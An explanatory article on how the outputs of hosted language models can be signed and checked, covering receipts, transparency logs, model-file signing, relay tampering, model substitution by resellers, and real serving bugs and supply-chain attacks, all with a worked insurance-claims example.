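# Signing and Cross-Checking the Outputs of Machine-Learning Models

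## What is checked when a model's output is verified, and against whom?

Verifying a machine-learning model's output means checking who issued it and which model, settings and software produced it. This is needed because organisations that use large language models rarely run the models themselves. Instead, they send text over the internet to a provider, which sends text back. The reply usually includes the model's name, but the provider fills that in, and nothing in the text ties it to a particular model.

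The provider runs the model, and the client uses its output. The verifier checks how the provider produced the output, and can be the client, an outside auditor, or another machine.

Providers currently supply little evidence that can be used to verify an output. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none of these four large vendors attaches a certificate to each output that binds it to the input, the weights and the machine. Anthropic and Google do sign some intermediate material, such as passages of a model's reasoning, so that their own servers can recognise it when a client sends it back. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

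### One request through a hosted model

An insurer might sort incoming claims with an open-weight language model, one whose weights anybody can download, and pay a provider to host it. For each claim, the insurer's software sends the claimant's account, the repair estimate and an instruction to answer with one label: "pay", "adjuster" (a person should look at it) or "investigate" (possible fraud). The contract names the model, the number format of its weights and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Because the weights are public, an auditor can hold a copy, which normally only the developer can do with a closed model.

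The insurer's request is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. If it goes straight to the provider, TLS protects it all the way. Many clients, however, buy access through a relay, an intermediary that forwards requests to other companies' models, often at a lower price. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relay sits between two encrypted connections, one to the client and one to the provider, and must decrypt each message to pass it on. It can therefore read and change both the request and the answer without breaking any encryption.

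The provider's server wraps the messages in a template and often adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the client may never see. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different hidden instructions can change the label on a claim as easily as different weights can, and clients have few ways to notice. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official services. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count, and the client could not tell whether somebody had added text or padded the bill.

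The model then processes the tokens using its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. This produces the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. This step can go wrong if the server has loaded the wrong weights file or a quantized version, which uses fewer bits per number, or if a chip miscalculates.

Next the server turns the scores into one token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking inference against a trusted copy, set out the method that most modern serving software uses. The server discards unlikely tokens, keeping only the *k* highest scores (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold *p* (top-p). A random-number generator, started from a sampling seed, supplies a noise value *z* for each remaining token, and the server picks

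*t* = argmax over *i* of (ℓᵢ + *T* · *z*ᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. The noise follows a particular distribution, the Gumbel, so that each token wins with exactly the probability that its logit and the temperature imply.

Suppose each of the insurer's labels is a single token, *T* is 1, and the logits for a claim are 2.0 for "pay" and 1.5 for "adjuster". One seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9, for totals of 2.1 and 2.4, and the claim goes to an adjuster. Another gives 0.6 and 0.2, for totals of 2.6 and 1.7, and the insurer pays. An honest provider could get either result, but a provider who can choose the seed freely can also try seeds until the label it wants comes up. Fixing the seed in advance prevents this and makes this step deterministic, so the same logits always give the same token. The logits still vary slightly between machines that run the model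 correctly, mainly because computers round differently when they add numbers in a different order.

The server appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so an early error feeds into the computation of every later token. When the answer is complete, the server converts the tokens back into text and sends it with a model name and a token count. At this last step, it could instead send a stored answer to an earlier, similar request and skip the computation.

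Checking any of this requires a written specification of what should have happened. Karvonen and colleagues specify the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the answers of closed models, also includes the tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts and stopping rules. The insurer's contract lists three items and leaves most of these details unspecified.

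### Hashes, signatures, nonces and Merkle trees

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing one bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A developer who publishes the hash of a weights file therefore commits to that exact file, because the hash of any altered version won't match. The published hash is called a model commitment.

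A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm, even years later, that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. TLS, by contrast, assures the insurer during the connection that the data come from the provider's server, but the insurer cannot later prove to a court what the server sent, because both ends held the keys that protected the traffic.

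A **nonce** is a number used only once. If the insurer puts a new random nonce in every request, and the provider must sign the answer together with that nonce, nobody can reuse an earlier signed answer for a new request.

A **Merkle tree** covers many records with a single hash. The provider hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Anyone who has the root can check that a record belongs to the set by using the few hashes paired with those on the record's path to the root. For about a million records, that takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Changing any record changes the root, so one signature on the root protects all the records.

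### Who issued it, what produced it, and is it right?

People who ask for a "verified" output may want an answer to any of three questions:

- **Issuer:** who issued this output?
- **Computation:** what computation produced it?
- **Correctness:** is it right?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. If the provider signs each label it returns, the insurer knows for certain who issued it, but knows only what the provider chose to record about the computation. Song objects to signed receipts for this reason, calling such a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Conversely, an auditor who recomputes a label with the public weights and gets the same result may be satisfied about the computation, but still not know whether the provider sent that label or an employee typed it into the file afterwards.

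Verifying that the right model was run faithfully does not establish that its output is correct. The right model can label an honest claimant a fraud, while a cheaper substitute can label the same claim correctly. Someone has to inspect the car involved in the claim to find out whether the label is right.

### Faults and attackers

What a verifier should check depends on what might have gone wrong. The table lists each fault or attacker with what it alters. Any of them can make an answer wrong, so the last column lists only the issuer and the computation.

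| Fault or attacker | What it alters | In the insurer's case | Question in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | A number in memory or in mid-calculation | A single claim gets a stray label, or the server crashes | Computation |
| Software bug | Routing, arithmetic or the choice of tokens | Some share of claims get worse labels until someone notices | Computation |
| Tampering on the network, including by a relay | The request or the answer in transit | "Investigate" leaves the provider and "pay" arrives | Issuer |
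| Intruder on the server | Weights, prompts, answers, even the signing key | Claims from one repair shop always pass | Issuer and computation |
| Provider who substitutes a cheaper model | Weights, number format, hidden prompt, length of text read | The insurer pays for a large model and gets a small one | Computation |
| Client who forges an output | The record after delivery | The insurer shows a regulator a label that the model never gave | Issuer |

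Meta (2025) reports that silent data corruption, where a chip miscalculates and leaves no trace of an error, now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for stray bit flips. A persistently faulty chip in a serving cluster can give wrong results to thousands of users.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how a single flipped bit affects a language model. They deliberately flipped bits while running six small models, of 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, on a graphics processor. One flip disturbed 21.7% of runs on average. Most of the disturbed runs crashed, which a client would notice. The silent errors came largely from numbers that jumped by many orders of magnitude. In one run, a value near 0.2 became about 6.8 × 10³⁷ and the model kept running. The 21.7% figure applies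 only once a flip has occurred, so it doesn't estimate how often answers go wrong in normal service.

Whether researchers find tampering depends on where they look. Liu and colleagues bought or collected 428 routers, their word for relays, many of them free services from public communities. Nine injected malicious code into the answers. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses to fixed coding and setup requests and confirmed no injected content. Their sample was smaller and excluded services that took only cryptocurrency, and their requests would not have set off an attack triggered only by a longer session or by credentials. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that tampering occurs but is rare, and that a few harmless test questions are a poor way to detect it.

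An intruder could change a model's answers without the provider's cooperation. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how, on October 21, 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, gateway software that sits between a company's programs and its model providers. The release stayed on the main Python package index for less than two hours. It stole passwords and access keys and could load tools for running further code. Nobody has reported altered answers, but a gateway handles prompts and answers in readable form, so anyone who can run code there could change them.

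The provider who substitutes a cheaper model has the most obvious motive, which is to save money. Song lists seven ways to do this. The provider can run a smaller or older model, store numbers with fewer bits, skip layers, drop earlier parts of a long text, or swap the hidden prompt or reduce the reasoning effort. It can also let a small model draft the tokens without having the large model check them, or replay a stored answer. The insurer would struggle to notice any of these, because a one-word label offers almost no style or detail to judge by.

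Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute one model for another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers with a fingerprint method, which sends chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Wu and colleagues compared answers to factual questions and flagged nine of their 20 relays in a first round. Seven of those nine were among the ten relays that undercut the official price.

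Neither team could see which model was running. A fingerprint match is probabilistic, and an altered prompt or a cached reply can also change the answers. Even honest hosts of the same open model differ measurably. Results also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. These figures are good grounds for suspicion but too weak to prove wrongdoing by any one seller.

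Verification usually protects the client, but when the client forges an output, the provider or the public needs protection from the client. For example, an insurer sued by a claimant might present a forged record in which the model recommended "investigate" when it had returned "pay". If the record is an unsigned text file, it cannot prove which answer the model gave.

Accidents and attacks also require different kinds of checking. A sample of test requests will catch a chip fault that occurs often enough, because the fault does not depend on whether a request is a test. But a dishonest relay or provider may recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

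### The serving bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how software can degrade a model's answers without an attacker. Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025. By late August the complaints were frequent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation, and its engineers found three separate bugs with overlapping effects.

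The earliest was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

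On August 25 Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some got obvious syntax errors in the code the model wrote. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2.

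The remaining bug could remove the most likely token from consideration. Large models run across many chips, so finding the highest-scoring tokens requires comparing numbers across them. Claude's next-token probabilities used a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations that should have identified the same top token sometimes didn't, and that token was dropped. Anthropic had seen this symptom in December 2024, when the temperature was set to zero, and had added a workaround.

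On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method the servers used to find the top-scoring tokens quickly. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), that method returned completely wrong results.

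Suppose the insurer's model gives the label "pay" a probability of 0.95, "adjuster" 0.04 and "investigate" 0.01. If "pay" disappears, the server draws from the other two labels, and one in five routine claims like this goes to the fraud team.

The fault depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4, after about ten days. On Claude Opus 3, where user reports were consistent with the same bug, the change stayed in place until September 12. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 until that day. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

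Karvonen and colleagues cite this episode as a reason to verify inference. They attribute the stray Thai characters to the missing top token, whereas Anthropic says the faulty configuration caused them.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the bugs. Its benchmarks did not show the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like random decline.

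Signatures would not have helped, since Anthropic did issue the bad answers and every signature would have been valid. In the case of the missing token, a hash of the weights would have matched too, because the fault lay in the code that chooses tokens. The engineers exposed the fault by running the same operation on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results. A second TPU with the same compiler might well have repeated the error.

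In March and April 2026, users again complained about Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the product built around the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort. Once a session had sat idle for an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from it. A new line in the system prompt, which capped the length of replies, lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The servers that run the model worked properly throughout. A verifier who recomputed the answers from the requests as sent, which already reflected these changes, would have found no errors. The insurer's contract should therefore specify the system prompt and reasoning settings as well as the model's name.

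## What does a signature on a model's output prove?

A signed receipt is a short record of one inference, with the provider's digital signature. The signature proves that someone holding the provider's private key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. How much the insurer can conclude from this depends on what the record contains and who might be cheating.

Four designs from 2026 show what a receipt needs, though none is a standard. Three are Internet-Drafts: *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), and *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026). An Internet-Draft is a proposal that any individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, and it expires after six months. The fourth design, *AEX* (Guan,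 2026), is an add-on for existing model services, and Guan built a prototype.

### A receipt for one claim

Suppose the insurer sends a claim to the model and gets the label "investigate". A full receipt would contain these fields:

| Field | Value for this claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash | Hash of everything the insurer sent | A relay lowers the repair estimate before forwarding the claim, and the insurer gets a genuine signature on the answer to a different question |
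| Output hash | Hash of the reply | A relay changes "investigate" to "pay" |
| Model identifier | Exact version, with the hash of its weights | A reseller charges for a large model and passes on a genuine receipt from a small one |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 and a seed, both chosen by the insurer | The provider tries seeds until it gets the label it wants |
| Client nonce | A random 128-bit number | A relay sells the same stored answer twice |
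| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03 UTC | Nobody can tell whether the label came before or after the insurer refused the claim |
| Key identifier | "December 2026" | The verifier tries every key the provider ever published, and may accept one that a thief holds |

Both sides must agree on the exact bytes of a request before anyone can hash it. Most model services use JSON, a text format in which the same content can have different spacing, field order or spellings of a number, such as 1 and 1.0. Each variation gives a different hash, so an honest receipt could fail the check. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each request. Repeated fields also make fraud possible. If a receipt contains the "model" field twice, with a different model name each time, some programs read the first and others the second, and the same signature is valid for both. Chueayen therefore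 tells verifiers to reject any receipt with repeated field names. Flores avoids the encoding problem for replies by signing the bytes exactly as the provider served them, apart from compression.

A request hash can fail to match without fraud, because companies often run gateways that add instructions or tracking fields to a request. Flores has the client's software report the change without rejecting the reply. Guan lets the client choose which fields the hash covers, and lets each trusted intermediary sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one.

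Sampling settings are easy to miss because neither Flores nor Sharif gives them their own field. Flores hashes the whole request, including any temperature or seed the insurer wrote into it. Sharif describes a hash of the input prompt, which would leave them out. Neither hash covers what the provider fills in, such as a default temperature or a hidden system prompt, so the insurer should write every setting it cares about into the request. Guan also allows a second hash, of the request as the provider ran it with its defaults filled in.

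The model identifier must also be precise. Providers often use one name for successive versions of a model. As Flores points out, a receipt with such a name proves only that one of those versions answered.

The nonce matters most when two requests are identical. The insurer might submit a claim twice to see whether it gets the same label, and a relay could pay for one answer and return it both times. The second response would then have the right request hash but the wrong nonce. This check works only if the client chooses the nonce, because the client cannot tell which request a number chosen by the provider belongs to. The provider can still reuse a stored answer by signing it again with the new nonce.

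### Checking the receipt

To check a receipt, the insurer's software does the following:

1. It gets the provider's public keys from a source that it already trusts.
2. It finds the key that the receipt identifies and checks that the provider has not withdrawn it.
3. It hashes the request it kept and the reply it received, and compares both hashes with the receipt.
4. It checks that the nonce and model are the ones it asked for, and that the time is close to the time of arrival. Flores and Sharif both suggest a limit of five minutes.
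5. It verifies the signature over the whole record.

The first step, finding the provider's key, is the easiest to get wrong. A reseller could sign replies with its own key and include a link to its list of keys. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the reseller signed. Flores therefore has the client look up the keys of the provider it meant to contact and ignore any directions in the reply about where to find them. A registrar publishes a signed list of providers and their keys, and each provider also puts a hash of its keys in the public directory records for its web domain. An attacker would need both the registrar's signing key and control of the provider's domain to pass off a false key as the provider's.

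An attacker can also remove the receipt and hope that the client accepts the reply without it. To prevent this, Flores lets a provider declare publicly that it signs every reply, so the client can treat a missing signature as a failure. Guan lets the client mark a receipt as required in its request, and a service that cannot supply one has to return an error.

### Replacing and withdrawing keys

Providers replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen key is useful only for a limited time. Sharif proposes three levels of key. A root key, which lasts for years and stays in a tamper-resistant device, signs a key for each family of models. That key signs the short-lived keys that sign replies. The provider replaces these short-lived keys at least once a month and keeps each old public key on its website for another 30 days. After that, the public key remains only in the provider's archive.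 A lawsuit over a claim may begin years later, so the insurer should save the receipt together with the public key and the signed records that tie that key to the provider.

Under Flores's rules, receipts signed before a routine key replacement stay valid. But if a thief may have had the key, every receipt signed with it becomes invalid, including old ones, because a thief can write any date into a receipt. The client receives notice of the key's withdrawal when it next fetches the list of keys, and Flores recommends that each list expire after an hour.

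This rule lets a dishonest provider disown an embarrassing receipt by reporting that somebody stole the key. Flores concedes that an outsider cannot tell a real theft from a false report, and advises clients to save the list of keys they used and the result they got at the time.

### Signing a reply that arrives in pieces

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending it in pieces as the model produces it. The provider can't sign the full reply until it is finished, so if that is the only signature, the user may have read the whole reply before the client's software finds that the signature is bad. Flores uses two signatures. The first arrives before any text and covers the provider, model, nonce and request hash, so the software can reject the wrong provider or model before displaying any of the reply. The second arrives at the end and covers the full text. The software must reject anything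 after the second signature, because otherwise an attacker could add a sentence there and have it displayed as verified.

An attacker can also cut a reply short. Suppose the insurer asks for a reason as well as a label, and the model writes "Pay, unless the photographs show older damage." A relay that stops after the first word changes the decision without altering a character. Guan detects this with a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels and the optional second request hash, the provider and client both start from the request hash *r* and update the chain with each piece *C*ᵢ:

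*h*₀ = H(*r*), *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, H(*i*, *C*ᵢ)).

The provider signs the last value, *h*ₙ. If anyone removes, adds or reorders a piece, the client gets a different value and the signature fails. The provider can also sign some of the earlier values, so that a client whose connection drops knows how much of the text is genuine. However, a gateway that only regroups the pieces also breaks the chain. In Guan's solution, a trusted gateway signs a statement linking the original reply to the new version, but the client can then verify the reply only once it is complete.

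### Holding the provider to one set of records

A signature stops other people from changing the provider's records, but the provider can sign two versions of the same record. It could give the insurer a receipt for "investigate" and later show a regulator one for "pay" with the same nonce and time. Both signatures would be valid. The provider could also show different lists of keys to different people.

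A transparency log makes this hard to hide. The provider submits a hash of each receipt to a public append-only list. The log's operator arranges the list as a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root, which the insurer can use to confirm that its receipt is in the log. As the log grows, the operator must also supply hashes showing that the new tree contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.

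The operator might still keep two logs, one for the insurer and one for the regulator. But the two logs would have different roots, so the insurer and the regulator can expose the fraud by comparing the roots they received. Two different signed roots for lists of the same length prove that the operator cheated. This works only if people compare roots, so logs of this kind usually have independent witnesses who collect them.

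A log also helps to date receipts. Chueayen stresses that the signer chooses the time on a receipt, so the signature shows only that the signer wrote that time. If a third party watches the log, an entry shows that the receipt existed by the date it was logged. This makes it harder for a signer to disown a receipt by claiming that the key was stolen, because a thief who took the key in June could not have logged a receipt in March.

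A log cannot reveal a receipt that nobody submitted. Chueayen says a verifier can find omissions only with a record that the signer did not produce. The insurer has its own list of requests, so it can look for any that have no entry in the log. Flores and Chueayen both leave the design of a log to later work.

### What providers sign today

No major provider signs whole replies. When Sharif published the draft on March 31, 2026, no production system signed individual outputs in a way that tied them to a model version and its training data. The draft, which expired on October 2, proposes a chain of signed records linking each reply to the deployment, the weights and the training data. The answer itself still has no signature in the sample replies in Anthropic's current documentation.

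Anthropic and Google do send fields that they call signatures, but these serve another purpose. The server gives the client an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning to send back, so that a later request can continue from it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the signature field contains this encrypted copy, and the server uses it to verify that Claude produced the reasoning. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer tested the field and concluded that it holds authenticated encryption rather than an actual signature, so only someone with the secret key can check it.

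Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for the Gemini models. With Gemini 3, the client must return this field when the model calls an outside tool, but Google doesn't enforce this for plain text. Google also publishes dummy values that developers can use to skip the check, for example when they bring in a conversation from another model.

Anthropic has since tightened its checks. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the server returns an error if the client has edited the conversation that came before the reasoning. This applies to Anthropic's newest models and, on some others, to accounts created since August 31, 2026. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic wants these checks to make it harder for competitors to extract Claude's reasoning and train models on it, and to protect private information in leaked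 transcripts. The insurer still could not use the field to prove to a court what Claude answered.

Such checks can also reject genuine material. In an incident report from January 23, *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised customers not to mix requests between its own service, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, because reasoning signed on one platform was causing errors on another. It fixed the fault for new requests within hours.

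Signed records are better established for images, video and audio. C2PA Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed history to a media file, which can include the tool that made the file and any later edits. Guan notes that the standard does not tie a model's reply to a request or address streaming. Content Credentials might help the insurer with photographs of a damaged car but would not help with the label.

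Some smaller services do sign replies. Phala, which hosts models in secure hardware, signs the hash of each request together with the hash of the response. EigenAI, another hosting service, issues signed receipts that people can use to dispute a result. The Python library *llm sign* lets anyone who runs a compatible service sign replies with the certificate that already protects their website.

### Is the provider's own word worth having?

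Supporters of signing argue that the large laboratories could sign every reply today. The cryptography is decades old, and the providers already manage keys and certificates for their websites. Flores expects signing to add little work for a provider that streams its replies, because it computes one signature when the text ends and sends one extra message, without delaying the text. If the provider makes a false claim about which model ran, the client then has a signed record of a claim that the provider could otherwise deny making.

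Critics raise Song's objection that a receipt is only a claim by the party under suspicion. Chueayen, who proposes receipts, agrees that they cannot show that the named model ran. Ansari lists lying about a model's identity as an attack a deployer could make, and finds that the available inference-time checks are ready for use only when the deployer cooperates.

Both sides are right, because they have different attackers in mind. A signature works very well against a relay. Flores considers a router that charges for one model and uses a cheaper one. The router can't forge a receipt, because it lacks the key. If it passes on the real receipt, that receipt names the cheaper model. If it sends no receipt, the client will notice, as long as the provider has promised to sign everything. An insurer that invents an "investigate" label for a court case also lacks the key, so it can't sign the label.

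If the provider itself runs the small model but signs a record naming the large one, every check succeeds. The checks also succeed after a chip fault, or when an intruder controls the server and has it sign altered answers. Keeping the signing key inside secure hardware makes it harder to steal, but an intruder who can submit records for signing doesn't need to steal it.

A receipt is still useful against a dishonest provider once there is other evidence. Suppose an auditor re-runs 500 of the insurer's claims with the public weights and finds that the labels do not fit the model in the contract. Without receipts, the provider can blame a relay or accuse the insurer of editing its files. If the insurer has receipts, the provider must instead explain why it signed those labels under that model's name. The re-run detects the substitution, and the signature shows who is responsible for it. This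 is a good reason to sign replies, as long as nobody presents a valid receipt as proof of which model ran.

### Deniability and privacy

Signing makes it harder for people to deny what they wrote, as well as what the model answered. A person can plausibly call a leaked chatbot conversation fake if it is unsigned, but if it has a receipt, anyone with the full text can confirm that it is real. Strangers have already used DKIM, the email signature scheme on which Flores based the receipt, to authenticate stolen emails. A provider could restore deniability by publishing its old private keys after a year or so, since anyone could then forge a receipt from that period. But the insurer's old receipts would also lose their value as evidence, unless a log had recorded them before the keys were published.

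A genuine receipt can also mislead. Sharif notes that anyone with access to a model can obtain signed outputs for inputs they choose. A user could ask the model to repeat an insult, then publish the insult and the receipt without the request. The request hash would not reveal the instruction, so a reader should ask to see the request before drawing conclusions from a signed answer.

Laboratories may also have a commercial reason to hesitate, because a client could share a signed analysis with people who would otherwise have paid for their own.

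Hashes create a separate privacy problem, because they hide only text that is hard to guess. The insurer's model has three possible labels. If the output hash covers just the label, anyone who sees the hash can hash all three labels and find the match. Requests are harder to guess, but many follow a template. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of a claim except for the customer, who is one of 500, and the repair estimate, which is in whole dollars up to 20,000. That leaves 10 million possibilities, which a laptop can hash in seconds.

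Guan mixes the client's nonce into the request hash, which makes guessing the request infeasible as long as the nonce is secret. Anyone who obtains the complete receipt has the nonce and can include it in every guess. Chueayen suggests that providers who need more privacy use a hash that depends on a secret key. This prevents outsiders from testing guesses, but also from checking the request hash themselves. For a public log, the simplest protection is to publish only a hash of the whole receipt. Since the receipt contains a random nonce, people who have never seen it cannot guess its contents from the hash, while the insurer can still prove that its copy matches an entry in the log.

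## How are model files and serving software verified before they run?

A signed receipt can identify a model by the hash of its weights. This helps the insurer only if the hash belongs to the files the developer released and the provider runs them on software that nobody has tampered with. The provider can check both before its server starts.

Model files usually reach a provider through a model hub, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Anyone who breaks into the hub or the provider's storage could replace the files. Google points out that people cannot inspect a set of weights the way they can read source code, so a small change is hard to spot. Files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run hidden code when a program opens them. The newer Safetensors format stores only data.

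### How a developer signs a model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's signature format as a standard.

A model is a folder of files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions. OMS therefore puts one signature on a list of all the files. By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a free signing service, and works like this:

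1. It hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
2. It creates a new pair of keys, and the developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and expires within minutes.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key, which the developer never needs again.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log. The time of the entry shows that the certificate was still valid when the developer signed.
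5. It saves the manifest, signature, certificate and log details in one small file that travels with the model.

The developer has no long-lived key to protect or replace. Companies that prefer to manage their own keys and certificates can use those instead.

To check a model, the provider's software verifies the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. Verification fails after the tester deletes the configuration file, even though the weights are intact.

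The provider must also tell the software whose signature to expect. Anyone with an account can get a Sigstore certificate, so an impostor can alter a model and give it a valid signature under another name.

Hashing a large model doesn't take long. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, a 131-gigabyte model takes a little over two minutes. The tool can hash files, and parts of large files, in parallel, so sixteen cores could finish in about eight seconds if the disk could read the data fast enough.

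*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking model files right after downloading them and again just before loading them into memory. It also advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it before publication. Google acknowledges that even then, the method assumes nobody has compromised the training system.

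The public log does not guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google argues that it does. A developer could sign two different versions under the same name and give each to a different client. Both signatures would appear in the log, but somebody would have to look for them. The insurer can protect itself by writing the hash of the manifest into its contract. This short value serves as a model commitment for the whole folder, including the tokenizer and configuration.

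### Who signs models today

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs just before publication, so models are unsigned between training and publication, which is the gap CoSAI warns about. The catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check it with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature proves that NVIDIA published the files, but users must still trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta.

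Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service might replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a careful provider would save the certificate in advance.

Google has tested signing on Kaggle, its own model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. It lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but the details it gives describe an experiment. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) also calls the Kaggle work a prototype.

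### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Providers often change a model before serving it. Suppose the developer stored one weight as 0.1372, and the provider switches to a four-bit format that allows only multiples of 0.05. The weight becomes 0.15. Nearly every other weight changes too, so the model's hash no longer matches the one the developer signed, and the signature check fails. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data, has the same effect. Someone who sees only the failed check can't tell whether the model was honestly converted or sabotaged.

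The provider can restore the link by signing a record of the conversion. CoSAI gives the general form of such a claim: identity A attests that model X came from process P with inputs I. For the insurer's model, the record would need:

- the hash of the original manifest, which the developer signed
- the exact version of the conversion program and its settings, including the number format
- the hash of any sample text that the program used to decide how to round
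- the hash of the new manifest

A verifier first checks the developer's signature on the original, then confirms that the record starts from that original and ends with the files now in use. The verifier must still trust the provider's account of the conversion in between. If the conversion program always gives identical results, an auditor can check that account by repeating the conversion from the public weights and comparing hashes.

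Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder because the training data may be private, the run may need many chips, and rounding differences can change the final weights. The auditor will therefore usually have to rely on the signed record alone.

In September 2025, CoSAI still described support for such records in the OpenSSF tool as a goal for future releases. Some serving software also quantizes weights while loading them, so a provider can run a model with fewer bits without leaving any converted files to check. The signed 16-bit files on disk pass every test because they are unchanged.

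### The software around the weights

A model needs a serving program, which depends on many other packages. Providers usually bundle these into a container image, a single file used to start identical copies of a server. A signature on the image identifies its publisher, but checking how the image was built requires build provenance, a signed record of which source code went into a package and which system built it. Many tools write these records in the common in-toto format, which OMS also uses for its manifests.

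The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how far a client can rely on such a record. At build level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot affect another or reach the signing key.

SLSA (2026) describes an attack on May 11, 2026 that exploited the difference. Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web programming tools. They submitted a code change that ran automatically inside TanStack's build system and planted malware in a store of files shared between builds. When the genuine release process fetched those files, the malware took a login token from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. The provenance records listed the correct source, builder and process, because the genuine process had run. The attack spread to more than 170 packages,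 including some from the AI company Mistral.

The SLSA project argues that a level 3 system would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in saying so, but the attack did depend on a shared store and an exposed signing identity, and level 3 forbids both. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and the project estimates that a simpler measure, an alert for releases from failed runs, would have revealed the attack within minutes.

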